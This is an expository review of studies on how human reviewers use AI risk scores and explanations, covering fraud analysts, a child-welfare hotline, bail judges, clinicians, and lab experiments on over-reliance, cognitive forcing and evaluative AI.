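An online retailer's fraud model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review most of those in between. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on three of these analysts, using past purchases from the middle band.

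The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays. All seven showed the details of the purchase, and six added the risk score. Five of those six also listed six reasons for the score, coloured red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three sets of reasons came from established methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. The other two were placebos, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the internet address.

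The researchers measured financial losses as well as accuracy. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They put the loss from blocking a genuine $100 purchase at $80, because the customer may abandon the purchase or shop elsewhere in future. The second column below gives total losses as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought, including revenue from future purchases.

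| Shown with the purchase details | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random reasons | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
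| Score and irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce lost revenue. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer cases, because the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. The established explanation methods did no better than the placebos.

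LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest losses. The difference in losses could be due to chance, but accuracy is still a poor measure here because only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. An analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate and catch no fraud.

In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But the design was less realistic because half the purchases were fraudulent, analysts could not escalate, and every error counted equally. People used to seeing little fraud may approve too much under these conditions, so an explanation that slows them down could help in the experiment but not at work.

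Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these features at once, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered most. Their own experiment also had only three analysts, who saw the displays in a fixed sequence: the details alone, then the score, and finally the explanations. Among the explanations, they saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. The researchers suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which may be why TreeSHAP took the most time.

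Explanations did make the analysts more confident in their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and between 27% and 36% with the established explanations. They recognised that the placebo explanations were poor and rated the information lower, but their decisions were no worse. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar pattern among 116 clinicians. Explanations increased their confidence and trust but not their diagnostic accuracy. A company that asked its staff whether to keep such explanations might therefore keep them because they increase confidence, not because they improve decisions.

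### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports a child who may be at risk, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have used a model that estimates the risk that the child will be reported again or removed from home. They see one score from 1 to 20 for each call. During the period studied, they saw no explanation of the score and no list of the inputs. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

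For some time, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that had records, so some scores were too low. Creating such errors on purpose for an experiment would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores.

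The workers had not ignored the tool. Among calls whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But workers didn't follow it blindly either:

- Of the calls that had the mandatory label on the screen, they investigated 66%. Of those that had the label by mistake, they investigated 57%.
- When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls for which this was too low, and about 30% of the others.
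- If the correct score called for the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate when the screen showed a much lower score, even one more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

The recalculated score is only another prediction, so the workers' agreement with it doesn't prove that they were right. However, the findings of later investigations support their judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

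The workers could do this because they had information beyond the score. They had spoken to the caller and could open the family's records. Most importantly, those records were correct even when the model's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always had the score, might be less able to do without it.

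It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped. A list of inputs might have revealed the fault, for example by showing "previous reports: 0" for a family the worker knew had several. It might also have discouraged workers from opening the records, just as participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues opened fewer source documents when they had a written explanation.

The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because its staff couldn't handle more. When staff are at capacity, investigating one family means not investigating another, so a reviewer can't investigate as a precaution whenever the score is in doubt. Laboratory experiments usually leave out this constraint.

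### Judges and a printed risk score

Courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. Local rules turn the scores and flag into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

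In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested whether the PSA changed judges' decisions. Court staff gave the judge a PSA printout if the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

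It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right, because once a judge sets bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) solve part of this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by comparing cases randomly assigned to be decided with or without the printout. Suppose 80 of every 100 people would cause no trouble if released without bail. If judges release 60 of these 80 without bail when they have the printout and 57 when they don't, they impose needless bail on 20 and 23 people respectively. The true figure may not be 80, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so the difference of three does not depend on it.

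Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the printout did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. Following the PSA in every case would have done worse than leaving decisions to the judges, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a similar trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 cases. Judges there made their first decision from a file, without hearing from the defendant or the lawyers. The Utah printout even listed the past events behind each input. The table shows the share of all cases in each trial in which judges departed from the recommendation. It compares the decisions of judges who did not receive the printout with what the PSA would have recommended.

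| | Dane, without printout | Dane, with printout | Utah, without printout | Utah, with printout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA favoured release, judge set bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not favour release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| **All departures** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** | **57.7%** | **51.7%** |

The printout raised judges' agreement with the recommendation by about 6 percentage points in both places. But judges in Dane County were mostly more lenient than the recommendation, while judges in Utah were much harsher. Even with the printout, Utah judges released only about 28% of the people it recommended releasing. Local practice, including the rules that turn a score into a recommendation, seems to heavily influence how often officials depart from the score.

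A departure may be a mistake, or it may reflect something the formula leaves out. In Dane County, for example, the law also required judges to consider a person's ties to the community. But departures can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. They found no comparable difference in their own study of the Allegheny hotline.

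The PSA estimates what a person will do if released, but a judge choosing between release and bail needs to know what difference bail would make. Even a judge who fully understood the PSA could not learn this from the score. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would be arrested again only if released without bail from people who would be arrested again either way. People in both groups can have the same high score, but bail prevents a crime only in the first group. An explanation of the score would list the same kind of criminal history for both groups, so it would not help the judge tell them apart.

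### Why field studies rarely isolate the explanation

Studies of tools in use show how people act when a decision could harm a child or a defendant, when cases are waiting, and when the file contains information the model was not given. They rarely show what an explanation contributes. Staff at the Allegheny hotline received no explanations. In Dane County and Utah, judges received either the whole printout or nothing, so the effect of the listed inputs can't be separated from the effect of the scores and the recommendation. The MASAI breast screening trial has the same limitation.

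Medical imaging studies often don't examine how AI explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that 15 did not mention explanations and three used them only during development. The remaining two showed explanations to clinical staff, but neither tested whether the explanations influenced decisions.

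Researchers could answer the question by making a small change to the Dane County design. Every judge would receive the scores and the recommendation, but court staff would add the list of inputs only in even-numbered cases. The stakes and workload would not change, and any difference in decisions beyond chance would come from the list. Researchers would still have to wait for the outcomes, as in the Utah study, which counted new arrests for two years.

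## Why do explanations often fail to help, and when do they succeed?

An explanation can raise a reviewer's average accuracy while making the reviewer worse at catching the AI system's errors. Suppose it adds *a* percentage points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs *b* points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the net effect is

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This is zero when *p* equals *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the AI is right more often than that, the explanation helps on average. For the medical students who chose drugs with GPT-4o's advice, the break-even point was 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, and GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.

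| Task and explanation | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students choosing drugs, written reasoning | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Public judging moles, written justification | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Law-school logic questions, written reasoning | +26.7 | +20.0 | None |

The formula counts every error equally. Per 100 cases, the medical students gained about 4.6 correct decisions when the advice was right and lost about 1.3 when it was wrong. The explanations would do harm overall if a lost decision did more than three and a half times as much harm as a gained one did good.

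In a yes-or-no task such as judging moles, an explanation that made people slightly more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have a break-even point of 50%. The 58% in the table is therefore no evidence that the text helped people tell right advice from wrong. In the drug task, which had five options, a figure below 50% doesn't prove that people could tell the difference either, because switching from one wrong drug to another doesn't make them less accurate. On the logic questions, people did better with explanations whether the AI was right or wrong, so explanations would help at any level of AI accuracy.

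Accepting more advice also limits what a reviewer can contribute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people who follow nearly all of an AI's recommendations are about as accurate as the AI. People who follow 90% overrule it one time in ten, so their accuracy must be within 10 percentage points of the AI's.

Few explanations have worked as well as those on the logic questions. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the change they tested improved appropriate reliance, five found that it did harm and six found no clear effect. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such mixed results.

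### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take any explanation, even an uninformative one, as evidence that the system is reliable. In the earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was 87% accurate and people alone 51%, some participants saw the AI's verdict with randomly highlighted words, which told them nothing about the reasons for it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 percentage points over the verdict alone (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for LIME's highlighting (7 to 13). Most of LIME's apparent benefit could therefore come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

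An explanation may also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them how individual features had influenced its answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perception was directly associated with fewer people giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the attitudes, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of showing explanations than about why people changed their answers.

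In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy on a set of questions rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a language model's analysis. They became more confident in 36% of cases and less confident in 5%. Some wrote that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed to come from a reliable or expert source. These comments show that such deference happens, but not how much of the change it explains.

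At least some people respond to what an argument says, not only to how fluently it is written. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that when a language model's guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments were more accurate than people who did not. Those who saw the arguments also moved less towards the guess when it was wrong than when it was right. If they had responded only to fluency, arguments for a wrong guess would have made them less accurate.

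### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Reading an argument about a passage, for example, may take as long as finding the answer in the passage.

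Five experiments with 731 people tested this, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, the drawn path made no measurable difference to over-reliance when the mazes were small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25). When they were large (50 by 50), and finding the exit unaided took much more work, the path reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The prediction failed for medium mazes, perhaps because they were still easy enough to solve without help.

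The researchers then gave other people the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". This version contained all the information in the drawing, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

In a follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be several per cent.

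Higher pay also reduced over-reliance in another experiment, in which 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. The AI was wrong one time in five, so if checking always led to the right exit, it would be worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower rate. A more accurate AI may give people less reason to check. If it were wrong only one time in 20, checking would be worth 2.5 cents per maze at the higher rate, but tracing the path would take the same work.

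The maze experiments are good evidence that effort matters, because the researchers varied it directly. But every wrong path went through a wall, which made the error visible. A medical AI's mistakes are rarely so obvious, and making an explanation easier to read won't help a doctor if it contains no visible error.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare solving a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route may require searching the whole maze, while checking a proposed route only requires following it to the end.

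Two explanations that look alike can differ in whether they help the reader check the AI's answer. One highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which settles where he was born. The other highlights praise for the special effects in a film review, to explain why the AI considers the review positive. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to discover this, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

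An explanation that reveals bad reasoning may not show whether the AI's conclusion is correct either. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust it, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor then has to read the scan from scratch.

Whether an explanation lets a reader verify an answer also depends on the question. Suppose somebody wants to know which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit proves that it is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well if shown the shortest path to each exit, but not if shown only the path to the recommended one.

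When a person can check an AI's answers perfectly, even a poor AI can help. In one of their examples, a person who is 80% accurate alone works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is correct and otherwise solves the problem alone. The person's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. In a fairer test, researchers would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

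Cohen and colleagues' experiment offers some independent support. Eighty people each answered ten LSAT logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right.

| Shown to participants | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's reasoning | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
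| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the AI's reasoning scored higher than the AI's own 60%. The expert-written explanations, from the study by Bansal and colleagues, supported right and wrong options equally. ChatGPT-5's arguments for its own mistakes may have contained steps that readers could more easily find fault with.

Each group had only 20 people, and those who saw the AI's reasoning still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The paper also reports exactly the same test result for correcting errors as for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

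People can miss an AI's errors even when they have all the information they need to find them. In the same study's visual puzzles, everything needed to solve them was on the screen, but people who saw a language model's reasoning corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate among the displays. Matching a written description to a pattern of shapes may take as much work as solving the puzzle.

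Many decisions can't be verified when the reviewer makes them. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other doesn't. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging reliance by whether the reviewer followed the judgment more likely to be right, their own or the AI's, rather than by how the case turned out. For example, if a reviewer knows that a cautious AI almost never approves a bad loan, it makes sense to accept its approvals and examine its refusals, even without explanations of individual decisions.

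### What an ideal reviewer would gain

Guo and colleagues start from a reviewer who makes perfect use of the available information. This ideal reviewer sees all the facts of a case, knows how often each combination of facts leads to each outcome, and always makes the best choice. Let *X* be the facts, *Y* the AI's prediction and *Z* an explanation that software computes from the two. If *R* is the average score of the ideal reviewer, then

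*R*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Y*).

A reviewer who has *X* and *Y* could compute *Z*, so *Z* adds no information about the outcome. A reviewer who has all three could ignore *Z*, so having it can't do any harm. The same reasoning applies to the AI's prediction if the reviewer sees everything the AI sees.

For example, an ideal loan officer would already know how likely an applicant with a given income, debt and payment history was to repay. This officer would learn nothing new from a bar chart showing that debt had raised the risk score. An ordinary officer might have overlooked the debt or misjudged how much it mattered, and the chart could help with either. Guo and colleagues also describe people who judge the risk correctly but still choose badly. Such an explanation can help only by offsetting human limits like these.

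The theorem doesn't cover explanations that contain new facts. For instance, a list of the model's inputs would have been new to workers at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline. A system that retrieves a medical guideline may show a doctor something not in the patient's file.

Researchers can also use this idea before they test an explanation, by collecting people's unaided decisions and estimating how much the explanation could add to the information those decisions already contain. Guo and colleagues did this for two existing experiments. For beer reviews, the explanations had almost nothing to add, and in the experiment they changed accuracy by between −2 and 0 percentage points. For fake hotel reviews, the real explanations contained roughly a quarter to two fifths of the useful information that people had missed. The researchers say their method could have predicted the disappointing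 result on beer reviews, though they already knew that result when they applied it.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld that a useful explanation must help people verify the answer. People can't use a general statement about the AI's accuracy to verify a particular answer, but if it shows that the AI is unreliable, they may make better use of their own knowledge. The disagreement partly depends on whether such a statement counts as an explanation, since it gives no reason for any particular decision.

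Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used the same idea to design a new display. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, and then to revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. They disguised two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales. People couldn't tell what these two facts were, but one of the two AI models could use them.

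Some people saw an ordinary SHAP explanation. Others saw the same explanation with highlighting on the facts where the AI could add the most to people's own estimates. The researchers chose these facts using unaided estimates they had collected beforehand from a separate group. With the model that used all six facts, the AI's help reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points with highlighting, 5.9 with SHAP alone and 6.0 with no explanation.

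The ordinary explanation gave no benefit beyond the prediction alone, and highlighting what people had missed added about one point. The researchers deliberately created the gap in people's knowledge, so the result shows only that the method can work when there is such a gap. The screen also described the highlighted facts as information that the model had and people lacked, which may have encouraged some people simply to trust the model more.

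The same paper suggests that people often leave useful advice unused. In existing data on deepfake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake. People's judgements contained about 15% when they had not seen the predictions and about 30% when they had.

### Learning from feedback

Someone who can't verify an explanation may still learn from experience which explanations to distrust. A radiologist who saw hundreds of heat maps, each followed by a biopsy result, might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it highlights the edge of the image. Few experiments give people this chance. Julian Berger and colleagues, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in the synergy meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants judged about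 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

| | Results | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference between the two rows was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, as we would expect if feedback teaches people how to use explanations.

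However, these are correlations between studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Those that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks, more motivated participants or AI systems better matched to people's abilities. Berger and colleagues checked other features of the studies one at a time and found effects in the same direction, but a handful of studies is too few to separate the effects of several differences at once.

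The figure of 0.30 also doesn't measure the benefit of adding an explanation, because it doesn't compare explained with unexplained advice. Bansal's participants, who all received feedback, achieved synergy with explanations but did equally well when shown only the AI's confidence. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, and compare their accuracy on later cases, once they had had time to learn.

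In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when the screen contained useful signals about when to do so. Learning also requires accurate and prompt feedback, which people often don't get at work. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. So even an officer who has used an AI system for years may have had little chance to discover which of its refusals were mistakes.

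## Which ways of presenting advice make reviewers think for themselves?

Reviewers who rarely learn how their cases turned out need some other reason to question advice. Some systems therefore hold back the AI's answer until the reviewer has chosen their own, and others never give an answer. Still others add a second source of advice that may disagree with the first.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

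A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that stops people from accepting advice straight away. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates, an error anyone could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph.

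Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others met one of these obstacles:

- they had to decide first, then saw the advice and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image;
- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
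| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed AI when AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for people who faced an obstacle. So the obstacles probably also led people to reject some good advice. When the AI was wrong, even people who faced an obstacle did much worse than people who had no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another.

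The common claim that people like the most effective designs least is less well supported than it sounds. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. Their wish to use the system often averaged 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91, but chance could explain both differences. However, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to be less accurate when the AI was wrong.

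In *To Trust or to Think*, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got the whole decision right more often with forcing (11%, compared with 2% without it). People who enjoy it less showed no significant gain on that measure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy mental effort less. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work on language models' factual errors in which forcing may have made people more inclined to accept what the AI told them.

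### An explanation without an answer

If a system explains the relevant facts but leaves out its conclusion, the reviewer has to work one out. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more this way. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

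The table shows how much people improved on average, as a fraction of the gap between their first score and a perfect score. For example, someone who went from 50% to 70% closed 0.4 of the gap. The last column is for facts on which the same people had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right.

| Help on the second question | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI help |
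|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own decision, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved the decision at hand, but people learned measurably more only when they saw the explanation alone, about as much as they learned from an expert's explanation shown after they answered. Repeating the explanation-only experiment with new participants gave the same result. Deciding first did not help people learn, perhaps because they simply accepted or rejected the recommendation once it appeared.

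The simulated AI was always right, so this study can't show whether leaving out the recommendation helps people reject wrong advice. The explanations were also easy to apply. For example, a person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat and sees avocado in only one of the meals hardly needs a recommendation.

### Evidence for and against each answer

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. Once the recommendation appears, the system still gives reasons for its own answer and little help with any other. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", in which the reviewer picks a possible answer and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

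In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely, much as a prediction set would, without singling one out. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way.

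Miller bases this proposal on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. But Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. The proposal is for important decisions that a person makes infrequently and has time to think about.

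One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a fact is under one answer with how common it is under the others:

weight = log(probability of the fact if the answer is true / probability of the fact if it is false).

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a house belongs in the cheapest third of the market. If 60% of cheap houses and 20% of other houses are old, the ratio is 3, so being old has a weight of log 3 = +1.10, which supports "cheap". If 25% of cheap houses and 50% of others are in a good location, the ratio is 0.5, so a good location has a weight of log 0.5 = −0.69, which counts against "cheap".

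For an old house in a good location, the weights add up to 0.41, equivalent to a combined ratio of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Without either fact, the odds of "cheap" are 1 to 2. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. Adding the weights assumes that age and location are unrelated among cheap houses and among the others. If old houses tend to be in good locations, the sum is misleading.

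### Testing evaluative AI on house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this method with 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the AI's answer and the weight of each fact for that answer. A second group saw the same weights but not the answer they belonged to. A third group saw the weights for all three price levels but no recommendation.

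| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Someone who gives 80% to a statement adds 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, so the score rewards people for being confident only when they are right. (In the two groups without a recommendation, "reliance" just means agreement with the AI's hidden answer.)

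Showing people evidence for every price gave the best Brier score. It greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased disagreement with right ones by a smaller amount. People took no longer than when they were given a recommendation. Showing only the evidence for a hidden answer did not work, apparently because people couldn't tell which price it supported. When Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices, those shown only this evidence mostly ignored the weights and relied on their own knowledge of houses. This may be why the result differs from the nutrition study, where the explanation made the answer obvious.

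People who saw evidence for every price used the weights more, which also made them vulnerable when the weights were wrong. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone in the group wrongly chose "medium", even though the system had not recommended it.

### A risk graph for infant videos

Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital used a similar idea on real patients. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a team building a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

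At first the clinicians saw only a single risk figure. For the second infant it was 1%, but they had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and one of them asked to see what the figure was based on. The developers had expected requests for technical explanations such as SHAP, but then they watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until everyone saw the same thing. So the developers added a graph of the risk in each five-second stretch, which showed the clinicians which parts of the video to rewatch.

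The system put the third infant's overall risk of cerebral palsy at 8%, with a rise in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist and judged it harmless without other signs. The system put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. One of them watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

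The graph clearly prompted the clinicians to look again, and it showed them something they could judge for themselves. But Sporsem and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians became more accurate. The hospital allowed the team to show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and nine infants would be too few to tell anyway. The closer watch on the eighth infant could have been a response to a real problem or to a false alarm.

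### Should the AI or the doctor go first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Each clinician worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and then entered their answers into the AI system. For both groups, the system could also produce a table showing where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

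Graders gave points for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI's output second, so that group's 7-point gain includes any benefit from looking at the case again. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score.

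The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first (1.1 to 16). The researchers suspect that the analysis is more persuasive before the clinician has formed a view, which fits the skin-diagnosis results of Xu and colleagues. Because the AI outscored unaided clinicians, the higher score doesn't show that clinicians who saw its analysis first were better at judging the advice.

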